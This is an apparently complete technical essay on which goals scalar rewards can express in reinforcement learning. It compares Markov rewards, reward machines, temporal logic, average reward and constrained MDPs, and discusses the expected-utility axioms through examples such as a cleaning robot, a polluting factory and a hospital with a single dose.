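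However, average reward cannot penalise anything that happens only a finite number of times. Suppose a robot can go around a flower bed or straight across it, and then stands at a charging post forever. Even if crossing the flower bed gives a reward of −1,000,000, this lowers the average by only 0.001 per step after a billion steps, and the effect keeps shrinking towards 0. The two policies therefore have the same long-run average. A Markov reward of −1 for crossing the flower bed distinguishes them, as does the LTL formula "never cross the flower bed".

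*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses a similar example to show that average reward can even fail to identify the best policy. A car should visit a petrol station exactly once, which requires it to remember whether it has already been there. After the visit it drives forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for driving, the same as for a car that never visits the station.

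Combining average reward with a reward machine solves this problem. The machine has states for no visits, one visit and more than one, and gives a reward of 1 for each step of driving after exactly one visit. The car's long-run average reward is then 1 if it visits exactly once and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that a similar construction exists for every LTL formula. Any policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability that the formula is true. The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities to build it. No translation into discounted rewards can do the same for all formulas. The guarantee covers only the best policies, so average reward may rank the others differently from their probability of making the formula true.

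The frameworks can also be combined lexicographically, with a formula taking priority over average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) maximises average reward among the policies that satisfy a liveness property, such as returning to a charger infinitely often. The formula is only true or false, so average reward is used to rank the policies that satisfy it.

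### Regularised reward

Regularised reward changes the reward at each step by an amount that depends on the policy's action probabilities in the current state. A common choice is a bonus for entropy, which is −Σ p ln p summed over the actions, where p is each action's probability. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, and is 0 if the policy always picks the same action.

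Suppose an agent makes a single choice between A and B. The table shows its score with an entropy bonus, first when neither action earns a reward and then when A earns 1:

| Probability of A | Score if both actions earn 0 | Score if A earns 1 and B earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both cases, a mixture scores higher than either pure policy. No function of trajectories can produce this result, because there are only two trajectories here and the average score of a mixture must lie between their scores. Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and average reward all score or average over trajectories, so none of them can rank the mixture first. Subramani and colleagues prove the point by subtracting the entropy instead of adding it, which puts both pure policies above every mixture, a ranking that no function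 of trajectories can produce either.

The penalty can be any function of the action probabilities, not only entropy, and the function can be discontinuous. A designer could penalise any chance of going over the edge of the landing, however small, and so reproduce the ordering that reward machines cannot express. The customs office in the earlier example could penalise any policy that searches lorries with a probability below 0.5.

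However, regularised reward cannot express the cleaning robot's ranking or the one with the two corridors. A deterministic policy that chooses action A in some state always incurs the same penalty there, so we can include that penalty in the reward for A. Regularised reward can therefore rank deterministic policies only in ways that a Markov reward can. Average reward cannot express the cleaning robot's ranking either, because the two rooms contribute separately to the average.

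### Comparison with multi-objective RL

Inner combination can express any LTL, average-reward or reward-machine objective, because each averages a score over trajectories. The result holds for average reward because, under a stationary policy in a finite environment, a trajectory's average reward converges with probability 1. Subramani and colleagues argue that every trajectory has a long-run average because rewards are bounded, but a bounded average can oscillate forever without converging.

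Some of these translations are simple. To express "the robot never falls", a designer can give a reward of 1 for falling and let f equal 1 if the return is 0 and 0 otherwise. Others may need the method described earlier, in which the return encodes the entire trajectory.

Outer combination of several rewards can express the entropy bonus, but inner combination cannot. The outer function f can recover a stationary policy's action probabilities from its expected returns, as described earlier, and calculate the bonus from them. With three actions, one reward is not enough, because whatever the reward, some pure policy has the same expected return as a mixture with different entropy.

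The earlier goal of using all three actions also needs several rewards under outer combination, but a single LTL formula or reward machine can express it. The formula is "eventually A, eventually B and eventually C". The machine's state records which actions the agent has used, and the machine gives a single reward of 1 once the agent has used all three. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing each action with probability 1/3 gives an expected return of 0.64, while leaving one out gives a return of 0. The formula gives every policy that uses all three actions a score of 1, but the machine gives a lower return to a policy that rarely uses one of them, because the reward arrives later.

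The advantage of multi-objective RL over LTL and average reward depends on allowing f to be discontinuous. Expected returns change continuously with the policy, so outer combination with a continuous f cannot rank the safe policy on the landing above all the risky ones while ranking the risky ones equally, however many rewards it uses. Inner combination with a continuous f fails too, because a very small risk delays the fall so much that it hardly affects the discounted returns. If f must be continuous, LTL and average reward can therefore express an ordering that neither form of multi-objective RL can.

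## Which test of expressing a goal should count

Whether a single reward is enough depends on how much of the goal it has to get right. A designer may only need one chosen policy to score highest. Another may need every acceptable policy to score above every unacceptable one, or need the entire ranking to be correct. The cleaning robot has only four deterministic stationary policies, AA, AB, BA and BB, so we can count the goals that a Markov reward can express under each test:

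| What the reward has to get right | Possible goals | Goals a Markov reward can express |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen policy scores highest | 4 | 4 |
| Every acceptable policy scores above every unacceptable one | 15 | 13 |
| The same, and the acceptable policies also tie with one another | 15 | 9 |
| All four policies are in the right order, with ties allowed | 75 | 17 |

A supporter of scalar reward can cite the top row and a critic the bottom one, and both are right about the same robot.

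### One best policy

A Markov reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal by giving +1 for the policy's own action in each state and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate show which sets of policies can be optimal together. The designer chooses one or more permitted actions in each state and gives a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others. A policy that takes only permitted actions has an expected return of 0, and a policy that sometimes takes other actions has a lower one.

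Under a Markov reward, the best return the agent can get after taking an action in a state does not depend on how it reached that state. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it takes only the actions with the highest such return in each state. This result assumes that an optimal policy must be optimal from every state. If only the return from the start counts, an optimal policy can do anything in states it never reaches.

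No Markov reward makes a randomising policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate's example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If rock, paper and scissors earn 0.3, 0 and −0.3 on average against some opponent, the even mixture earns 0, while always playing rock earns 0.3. The mixture earns the average of the three rewards, so it can be optimal only if all three moves earn the same amount, in which case always playing rock is optimal too.

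The guarantee also covers only stationary policies. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) considers an agent that can reach the same state after either of two subtasks and should act differently in each case. For example, a robot entering the kitchen should wash up if it has just cleared the table, but put the vegetables away if it has just been gardening. If the state is only the robot's position, a Markov reward can make both jobs optimal in the kitchen, but then doing the wrong one is also optimal. The paper solves this by letting the reward depend on the previous subtask.

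Skalse and Abate call the single-policy test "rather trivial". A designer who can write the reward of +1 and −1 already knows the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to learn. The test also covers only the best policy. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the task is to reach a goal as quickly as possible on a small grid that also contains a fire. That description does not specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing still at the start.

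### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues separate the task from the signal that conveys it. They imagine a designer, Alice, who chooses a task, and an agent, Bob, who has to learn it from rewards. In a plain-language account of the work, DeepMind (2021) describes the question as whether there is always a reward function that can convey Alice's task.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task. Alice can divide the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, rank some policies against others, or rank trajectories of a fixed length. The paper's impossibility theorem states that, for each kind, some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. The example of the cleaning robot with two rooms proves all three cases. For trajectories, the first two steps are enough, because the returns of AB and BA still have the same total as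 those of AA and BB.

Abel and Ho later summarise the theorem as saying that every finite environment has an acceptable set that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, A and B, the possible acceptable sets are A alone, B alone, and both, and a Markov reward can express each of them.

Abel and colleagues distinguish two ways for a reward to express a set of acceptable policies. The strict version requires all acceptable policies to be optimal, so they must have the same expected return. The looser version only requires each of them to have a higher expected return than every unacceptable policy. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner accepts any policy that uses A in at least one room. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B meets the looser version, since AA, AB and BA have expected returns of 10, 5.263 and 4.737, and BB has 0. No reward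 meets the strict version, because J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB), so if AA, AB and BA all have the same expected return, BB must have it too.

### Finding the reward or proving there is none

Designers do not have to search for a reward by trial and error. For the strict version, the algorithm of Abel and colleagues has four steps:

1. List the neighbours of the acceptable policies, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
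2. Compute the discounted visits of every acceptable policy and every neighbour.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require the acceptable policies to have equal expected returns, and each neighbour to score lower by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible, keeping the rewards within fixed limits. If ε is positive, the rewards express the task. If it is not, no Markov reward does.

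For the robot, the acceptable policies are AB and BA, and their neighbours are AA and BB. If AB and BA both have expected return J equal to v, then J(AA) + ε and J(BB) + ε must each be at most v. Adding these gives J(AA) + J(BB) + 2ε ≤ 2v. But J(AA) + J(BB) equals J(AB) + J(BA), which is 2v, so ε cannot be positive.

The algorithm can ignore all other policies because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its expected return. The optimal policy must be acceptable, because a path of such changes from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one would pass through a neighbour, and every neighbour scores below every acceptable policy. A path from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one must therefore enter the acceptable set, and the last policy before it does so is a neighbour. The unacceptable policy scores no higher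 than that neighbour, so it also scores below every acceptable policy.

This greatly reduces the number of comparisons. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies, but each has only 30 neighbours, so with two acceptable policies the program needs at most 60 comparisons.

However, simple reward values may not be enough. Abel and colleagues prove that if the designer can use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, finding rewards that satisfy a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. They construct an environment in which rewards satisfy the comparisons only if they encode a solution to a logic puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

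### How often a reward exists

To find out how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random acceptable sets in small environments. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities. They varied six features one at a time, including the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor and the size of the set, and tested 200 sets at each setting.

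At nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. A reward existed clearly more often when the acceptable policies did not have to tie. The proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew, and fell most sharply as the acceptable policies became less alike. The result about permitted actions explains this. If two policies differ in three states that the agent always visits, making both optimal makes all eight combinations of their choices optimal.

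The experiment shows that inexpressible sets are not rare, but it does not measure how often a designer would encounter one. People do not choose acceptable policies at random, and policies that serve the same purpose may be more alike than random ones. According to the paper, the trends may also depend on the environments used.

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues trained an agent on the grid with the fire, where moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious, which chose a safe sideways move next to the fire and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, agents with the designed reward quickly learned one of the two policies. Agents with the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, ended slightly short of a perfect match because different behaviour scores higher under that reward. The designed reward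 therefore works in training, which is unsurprising because Abel and colleagues had built the acceptable policies into it.

### Thresholds and convex hulls

In the looser version, a single reward expresses a goal if some threshold separates the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. Miura states the exact condition for this in terms of convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle.

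For finite sets of policies, a suitable reward and threshold exist exactly when the convex hull of the acceptable occupancy measures does not overlap with that of the unacceptable ones. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so averaging occupancy measures on one side of a threshold gives another on the same side. A point in both hulls would therefore have to be on both sides, which is impossible. If the hulls do not overlap, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a hyperplane between them, which defines the reward and the threshold.

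For the robot, the two hulls are the diagonals of the rectangle described earlier. They cross, so one reward with a threshold is not enough.

With several rewards, Miura accepts a policy if it reaches a threshold on each of them. The condition is then weaker, requiring only that no unacceptable policy be inside the hull of the acceptable ones. The hull of the unacceptable policies no longer matters, because each unacceptable policy can have its own reward whose threshold excludes it.

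In Miura's solution for the robot, the first reward excludes AA and the second excludes BB. Miura proves that rewards can always separate acceptable deterministic policies from unacceptable ones in this way, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. This is because the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the space of occupancy measures, and a corner is never an average of other points.

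However, the method also accepts the policy that chooses A or B with equal probability in both rooms, although half the time this policy takes the same action in two successive rooms. Its expected returns are (5, −5), which pass Miura's thresholds of 2 and −8. Different rewards or thresholds would not help, because the policy's occupancy measure is halfway between those of AB and BA, so it reaches any threshold that both of them reach. To exclude it, the owner needs a different rule, such as the absolute value of one expected return from the earlier example, which is 10 for AB and BA and 0 for the random policy.

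The number of rewards may also be large. Miura's proof uses up to one reward for each unacceptable policy. In an environment with four states and three actions, if two policies are acceptable, the other 79 are unacceptable. One reward can often exclude several policies, but Miura does not give an algorithm for finding the smallest number of rewards needed.

### The case for ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate require a full ranking because training rarely reaches the optimum. For example, the reward of +1 and −1 makes AB optimal for the cleaning robot. But if training fell short of AB, the robot would earn more reward for AA, which the owner rejects, than for BA, which the owner likes just as much as AB.

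Subramani and colleagues add that a full ranking is the most sensitive test for comparing frameworks. An acceptable set is a ranking without the order inside each class. If one framework can express an acceptable set that another cannot, it can also express a ranking that the other cannot, but the reverse does not hold. The full ranking also matches decision theorists' question of which preference orderings a utility function can represent.

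The choice of test can change which framework is more expressive. For deterministic policies in a deterministic environment with one starting state, a formula of linear temporal logic can express any acceptable set, except those that separate policies with identical behaviour. The formula is true when the agent always acts as one of the acceptable policies would. Markov rewards cannot express all of these sets, as the cleaning robot shows, so temporal logic is more expressive under this test. If the objective must rank every policy, neither framework is more expressive, because a formula can only be true or false and so cannot put three such policies in strict order.

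### Distinctions nobody needs

A full ranking includes policies that act at random, which makes the test very demanding. For a system that gives one response to each prompt, as a language model does, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that two reward functions rank all random policies in the same way only if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant for each prompt.

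To prove this, suppose two rewards produce the same ranking. The expected reward under one must then be an increasing function of the expected reward under the other. Under either reward, a half-and-half mixture of two policies has the average of their expected rewards. The function must therefore preserve averages, and the only increasing functions that do so are straight lines.

For example, suppose one reward gives three responses 1, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.9 and 0. Both rank the responses in the same order, but they differ on how the middle response compares with a coin toss between the best and the worst. The coin toss has an expected reward of 0.5 under both, so it ties with the middle response under the first reward and loses to it under the second. A designer who specifies the full ranking has to settle every comparison of this kind.

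Few designers could compare every pair of policies, and many would see no reason to try. Even counting only deterministic policies, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about 550 billion pairs. Abel and colleagues therefore let Alice use a partial ordering. She might identify a few excellent policies, some good ones and some to avoid, and leave other comparisons unspecified. Abel and Ho also cite the philosopher Ruth Chang and the economist Robert Aumann, who argue that some alternatives cannot be compared.

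Declaring two policies tied is a stricter requirement than leaving their comparison open, and some of the impossibility results depend on it. The customs office in the earlier example wants each lorry to have at least a 50% chance of being searched, and ranks all policies that achieve this equally. No score for individual trajectories can produce that ranking. But a Markov reward of 1 per search puts every policy that meets the requirement above every policy that misses it. An agent trained on this reward would search every lorry, which is acceptable by the office's own standard. If searches were expensive, the office would have a reason to object, but then it would not rank searching half the lorries and searching all of them equally.

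This does not remove the cleaning robot's problem. Its owner only needs AB and BA to each rank above AA and BB, and no Markov reward can satisfy those four comparisons. Nor can a Markov reward work for a designer who wants each of two conflicting rewards to reach a threshold. The acceptable policies are in the middle of a range with unacceptable ones on both sides, so the convex hulls of the two groups overlap. These examples are better evidence against scalar reward than ones that depend on exact ties.

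A full ranking of policies is a sensible test for Subramani and colleagues, who want to detect every difference between frameworks, but it is stricter than a designer with a particular task needs. The designer needs the reward to correctly compare only the policies that training might produce, and only where the difference between them matters. A partial ordering can state exactly those comparisons. For deterministic policies, the linear program of Abel and colleagues either finds a reward that satisfies the ordering or shows that none exists.

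### One goal in many environments

All the tests so far let the designer choose a new reward for each environment. But designers often want a goal to carry over from one environment to another, for instance from a simulator to the real world. Abel and colleagues prove that there can be a reward that expresses a goal in each of two environments, even though no single reward expresses it in both.

In one example, an agent moves between two states. It should take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so the right policy always ends up in the first state. In the other environment, the effects are swapped, so the right policy ends up in the second state. A reward that depends only on the state would have to favour a different state in each environment.

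The proof does not cover rewards that also depend on the action. A reward of 1 for the right action in each state would work in both environments. The paper conjectures that similar examples exist for these rewards, and a class of tasks that Skalse and Abate call modal tasks provides some.

A modal task concerns what the agent could do, not only what it does. Skalse and Abate's main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which the agent can obey without ever going back. They formalise such tasks with a modal reward, which depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function. For example, the agent might lose 1 unit of reward for every step in a state from which it cannot reach the start.

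They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward produces the same ranking as the modal reward. The designer works out which states have no way back and penalises them directly. They call a modal reward "vacuous" if one ordinary reward matches it in every environment, so their further claim that no ordinary reward does this for a non-vacuous modal reward is true by definition. The claim that interesting modal tasks are not vacuous does need an argument.

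For the task of being able to return, two environments are enough. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can enter a room on the left or on the right. Inside, it can wait or try the door. In one environment the left door locks behind it, and in the other the right door does. Compare a policy that enters the left room and waits there for ever with one that does the same on the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, their returns under the modal reward are:

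| Environment | Wait in the left room | Wait in the right room |
|---|---|---|
| Left door locks | −9 | 0 |
| Right door locks | 0 | −9 |

The robot never tries the door under either policy, so each policy produces the same trajectory in both environments. An ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same return in both, so it cannot reverse their ranking from one environment to the other.

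Adding more rewards does not help, because their returns stay the same too. None of the seventeen frameworks can express this task with an objective that stays fixed across the two environments, because they all score or rank a policy by its trajectories or its action probabilities, and these are the same in both. Skalse and Abate point out that linear temporal logic describes only what happens along a trajectory, whereas computation tree logic can also describe the paths open to the agent, so it can express many modal statements.

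Skalse and Abate argue against relying on a different Markov reward for each environment, because the designer would have to list every state from which the agent cannot return. That requires a detailed model of the environment, and much of the point of reinforcement learning is that an agent can pursue a goal in an environment nobody has modelled. They also expect modal goals to be more reliable when a simulator is inaccurate. An agent that only avoids unsafe states may go right up to their boundary, which the simulator may have put in the wrong place.

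To make modal tasks practical, Skalse and Abate suggest giving the agent side tasks, which they call affordances. Each has its own reward and discount factor, and the main reward depends on how well the agent could do at the side tasks if it tried. For example, a side task could give a reward of 1 the first time the agent enters an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7. Its best possible return is then 1 if the agent could enter an unsafe state on its next step, 0.49 if it would take three steps and 0.04 if it would take ten. Subtracting this return from the main reward penalises the agent for being close to danger.

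For the ability to get back to the start, the side task gives a reward of 1 for reaching it, with a discount factor close to 1. Skalse and Abate multiply the main reward by a number that is 0 if the agent cannot get back and rises towards 1 as its best return on the side task increases. This works only if the main reward is never negative. If the agent loses 1 per step until it finishes a job, entering a room with no way out reduces that loss to 0, so the agent has a reason to lock itself in. Skalse and Abate outline how an agent could learn the side tasks alongside the main one but have not implemented or tested the method.

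## Whether it is reasonable to break the expected-utility axioms

A defender of scalar reward can accept all these impossibility results and still argue that the goals in them are unreasonable. Subramani and colleagues raise this possibility about their own comparison. Suppose an environment has finitely many possible trajectories, and a designer has a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries over them. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, either the designer ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to trajectories, or the ranking violates continuity or independence. If reasonable rankings must satisfy both axioms, designers may gain little from outer combination, or from any other framework that can do more than average trajectory scores.

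This argument counts against the customs office but not the cleaning robot's owner, whose ranking can be expressed by giving each trajectory a score. The office is indifferent between searching every lorry and searching half of them. Independence requires it to remain indifferent when each policy is mixed equally with never searching. But the first mixture means searching half the lorries and the second means searching a quarter, and the office accepts only the first.

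### A limit on expected harm

The customs office has a simple constrained goal. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected return of one reward while keeping the expected returns of others above set minimums. Bowling and colleagues use a small constrained MDP to show how such goals violate the independence axiom, and the following example uses equivalent numbers.

A factory has one batch to make. The dirty process earns a profit of 1 and emits 2 tonnes of a pollutant, while the clean process earns and emits nothing. The owner wants the highest expected profit with expected emissions of at most 1 tonne, and ranks every option within the limit above every option that exceeds it.

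| Option | Chance of the dirty process | Expected profit | Expected emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the processes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dirty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of "coin toss" and "clean" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Equal mixture of "dirty" and "clean" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Independence fails in three steps:

1. The owner prefers the coin toss to the dirty process, which exceeds the limit.
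2. Mixing each of them equally with the clean process gives the last two rows. Independence requires the owner to prefer the mixture that contains the coin toss.
3. Both mixtures are within the limit, and the one that contains the dirty process earns 0.5 instead of 0.25. The owner therefore prefers that one.

Continuity fails as well. The owner ranks the coin toss above the clean process and the clean process above the dirty one, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and the dirty process to be exactly as good as the clean process. But any extra chance of the dirty process pushes expected emissions over 1 tonne, which makes the mixture worse than the clean process. Without that extra chance, the mixture is the coin toss itself, which is better than the clean process. Bowling and colleagues give another example of this failure, but it does not work as printed because the option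 they treat as breaking the constraint satisfies it.

The factory does best by randomising. Csaba Szepesvári discusses this feature of constrained goals in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), drawing on Eitan Altman's book on constrained MDPs. As with the weighted sums earlier, charging the factory for emissions does not reproduce the goal, because at 0.5 per tonne every option scores 0, and any other charge makes one of the pure processes best. Altman shows that some optimal stationary policy randomises in no more states than there are constraints.

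Szepesvári acknowledges that randomising can be hard to defend to customers or in a self-driving car, because it makes decisions harder to explain and account for. But if the factory refuses to randomise, its only option within the limit is the clean process, which earns nothing.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. Bowling and colleagues conclude instead that constrained goals do not always fit their definition of a goal. The disagreement depends on whether an outcome that might have happened can make up for harm that did happen. Suppose a factory meets a limit on expected emissions by flipping a coin to choose between a clean and a dirty process. If the coin selects the dirty process, the factory emits 2 tonnes, and the chance that it might have run clean does not reduce those emissions. The limit on expected emissions is therefore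 hard to justify for a single batch.

The limit makes more sense for a regulator with 1,000 such factories. If each tosses its own coin, total emissions will be close to 1,000 tonnes. But that total is an actual outcome, so the regulator could satisfy independence by using a utility that depends on it. The drawback is that each trajectory would have to cover all 1,000 factories instead of one.

### Attitudes to risk

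In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues say that independence also rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and cite a paradox from the economist Maurice Allais. In a simple version, many people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option. No utility function for money fits both choices, because if u(0) is set to 0, the first requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 × u(4,000) and the second requires it to be less.

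Ordinary risk aversion is compatible with the independence axiom, since the square-root reward described earlier makes an agent cautious and still satisfies it. The Allais choices require more than risk aversion, such as giving special weight to certainty. Bowling and colleagues accept that people often depart from the axioms, but they distinguish people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. On that view, the Allais choices could be errors that people would correct if they saw the connection between the two pairs.

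Some rules that break independence are clearly mistakes. Suppose an agent scores each gamble by its mean minus its variance. It prefers a certain payment of 3, which scores 3, to a certain payment of 0, which scores 0. Mixing each equally with a payment of 0 turns the first into a coin toss between 0 and 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The toss has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it scores −0.75. The agent now prefers the certain payment of 0, even though the toss can never pay less than that.

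Bowling and colleagues use a variance penalty as an example of a goal that breaks their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and suggest adding information to the state. This can make the desired behaviour optimal in their example, but a scalar reward still cannot reproduce the whole ranking of behaviours, because the penalty also breaks the independence axiom.

### Fairness before a coin toss

Fairness provides a better case for breaking the axiom. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. The hospital can give it to Ann, give it to Bob or toss a coin. If each patient's utility is 1 with the dose and 0 without it, the utilities add up to 1 whatever the hospital does. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that a group that gives the patients equal weight must be indifferent between the three options.

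The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. This preference breaks independence, which does not allow a coin toss between two equally good options to be better than either. Diamond was willing to accept independence for an individual's choices but not for society's, because society also cares about how it reaches a decision.

The earlier rule of maximising the minimum expected return can express this preference. Under that rule, giving the dose directly to either patient scores 0 and tossing a coin scores 0.5.

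### Plans that change after the coin lands

Suppose the hospital tosses the coin, Bob wins, and the hospital then applies the same rule to the options still available. Giving the dose to Bob has expected returns of (0, 1), with a minimum of 0. Another toss has expected returns of (0.5, 0.5), with a minimum of 0.5, so the hospital tosses again. The same calculation applies after every toss, so the dose might expire before anyone receives it. At the start, the best plan was to toss once and give the dose to the winner, but a hospital that keeps applying the rule abandons that plan as soon as there is a winner.

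The factory has the same problem. Suppose a coin is tossed, and the factory must run clean if it lands tails, but the manager chooses the process if it lands heads. Before the toss, the best plan is to use the dirty process on heads, with an expected profit of 0.5 and expected emissions of 1 tonne. But once the coin lands heads, the dirty process has expected emissions of 2 tonnes, which exceeds the limit, so the manager tosses another coin to choose the process. A manager who always reconsiders this way has an expected profit of only 0.25 before the first toss.

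Decision theorists call an agent consequentialist if it decides by looking only at what can still happen, and dynamically consistent if its later preferences agree with its original plan. Peter Hammond showed in the 1980s that an agent with both properties must satisfy the independence axiom. An agent that breaks independence must therefore sometimes abandon its plans or take account of possibilities that can no longer happen.

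Szepesvári gives an example in which the best policy depends on where the agent might have started. The agent starts on the left with probability β and otherwise on the right. From the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. Starting on the right earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected return on the second reward must be at least 0. If β is more than 0.5, the best policy moves right from the left with probability (1 − β)/β.

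When β is 0.75, that probability is 1/3, and the main reward has an expected return of 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 = 0.5. But an agent that reconsiders after finding itself on the left can no longer count the reward it might have earned on the right, so it never moves, and the expected return falls to 0.25. An ordinary MDP avoids this conflict because it always has a deterministic policy that is best for every distribution over starting states.

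An agent can also choose a policy at the start and follow it without reconsidering. This is a natural reading of outer combination, which ranks whole policies from the start. The hospital's policy would be "toss once, then give the dose to the winner", provided the state records who won.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends agents that take past risks into account. In Machina's view, a risk someone has borne still matters even if the bad outcome never happened. In the hospital case, this means Ann has already had a fair chance and has no claim to another toss. The hospital can keep its original plan, but it must then apply the minimum rule to what could have happened as well as to what still can.

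### Writing fairness into the outcome

A defender of independence can reply that the hospital has described its outcomes too narrowly. "Bob gets the dose after winning a fair toss" and "Bob gets the dose because the hospital chose him" are different outcomes. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if the recipient won a fair toss, 0.8 if the hospital chose the recipient without a toss, and 0.5 if the hospital ignored the result of a toss. Tossing a coin is then best at the start, and giving the dose to the winner is best afterwards, so the hospital satisfies independence and keeps to its plan.

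This requires the toss to be an event in the trajectory. If the hospital's policy chooses Ann or Bob with equal probability, the trajectory shows only who received the dose, so no score for trajectories can reward the policy for being fair. The designer would have to add a visible toss to the environment.

If a designer can always add the method of choosing to the outcome, almost any apparent violation of independence can be removed, which makes the axiom a weaker test of whether a goal is reasonable. Anyone who defends the axiom this way therefore needs to explain which differences between outcomes are legitimate. Fairness seems a good candidate, but a factory owner could also claim that emissions are less bad when they result from a coin toss, and few people would accept that. With outcomes this detailed, the theorem also requires preferences over lotteries that make little sense, such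 as one in which Bob is certain to receive the dose as the winner of a fair toss.

### Strict priorities

A lexicographic rule breaks continuity. Suppose a delivery robot's first priority is to minimise the chance of injury, and its second is to deliver parcels. Safely delivering ten parcels is better than safely delivering none, which is better than an injury. Continuity requires some gamble between the ten parcels and the injury to be exactly as good as safely delivering none. No gamble meets this requirement, because a gamble with any chance of injury is worse than safely delivering none, and one with no chance of injury is better.

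However, the rule satisfies independence. Mixing two policies with the same third policy shrinks the differences between their expected returns by the same factor on both objectives. If one policy was better on the first objective, it still is, and if they tied there, comparing them on the second objective still gives the same result. The robot therefore has no reason to change its plan after a coin lands. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner had already extended the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory to several dimensions in 1953 by dropping continuity.

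Strict priorities are consistent over time, but they can be extreme. The robot would leave 1,000 parcels undelivered to avoid an extra one-in-a-billion chance of injury. People who say that safety comes first still cross the road to buy a newspaper, so they probably do not want a rule this strict. They may instead want the agent to meet a minimum level of safety and then choose according to its other objectives. But a minimum on expected safety breaks independence, as the factory's limit does.

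### Goals that leave some options unranked

All seventeen frameworks produce complete rankings, either because they give each policy a number or because their definitions require it. Pareto comparison does not, because it ranks one policy above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For the delivery van, a policy with expected returns of (6, 5) ranks above one with (5, 5), but neither (5, 5) nor (0, 10) ranks above the other.

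Being unranked differs from being tied. If (5, 5) and (0, 10) were equally good, improving the second to (0, 11) would make it better than the first, but Pareto comparison still leaves (5, 5) and (0, 11) unranked.

Pareto comparison satisfies independence, because mixing two vectors with the same third vector never changes which is better on an objective. But an agent that freely swaps unranked options can still end up worse off. It might exchange (5, 5) for (0, 10), then (0, 10) for (4, 4). Pareto comparison permits each exchange, even though (4, 4) is worse than (5, 5) on both objectives. To avoid this, the agent has to remember what it gave up or settle on a complete ranking.

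A scalar reward can rank all policies without contradicting any Pareto preference. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the van's policies (5, 5), (0, 10) and (6, 5) score 5, 4 and 5.6. Any positive weights rank a policy above those it Pareto-dominates, but they also rank pairs that the designer deliberately left unranked. The reward therefore guides the agent without representing the designer's preference exactly.

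*Three Dogmas* argues that some goals should leave options unranked. Besides the earlier example of happiness conflicting with justice, Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They also borrow Ruth Chang's example that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. They conclude that reward functions exclude both incomparable goals, which leave some pairs of options unranked, and incommensurable goals, which have no common measure.

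These restrictions come from different axioms. Completeness rules out incomparable goals, but it doesn't require goals to have a common measure. The delivery robot satisfies completeness because it can compare any two policies, even though no number of parcels is worth an extra chance of injury. Continuity would force the robot to trade parcels against injuries at some finite rate. A designer who thinks that happiness and justice have no common measure can therefore keep completeness and give up continuity.

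Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, draw on biology to respond. They distinguish an organism's ultimate goal of surviving and reproducing from the goals that serve it, such as finding food and keeping a steady temperature. They argue that the ultimate goal violates completeness, because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, whose ways of living cannot be ranked on one scale.

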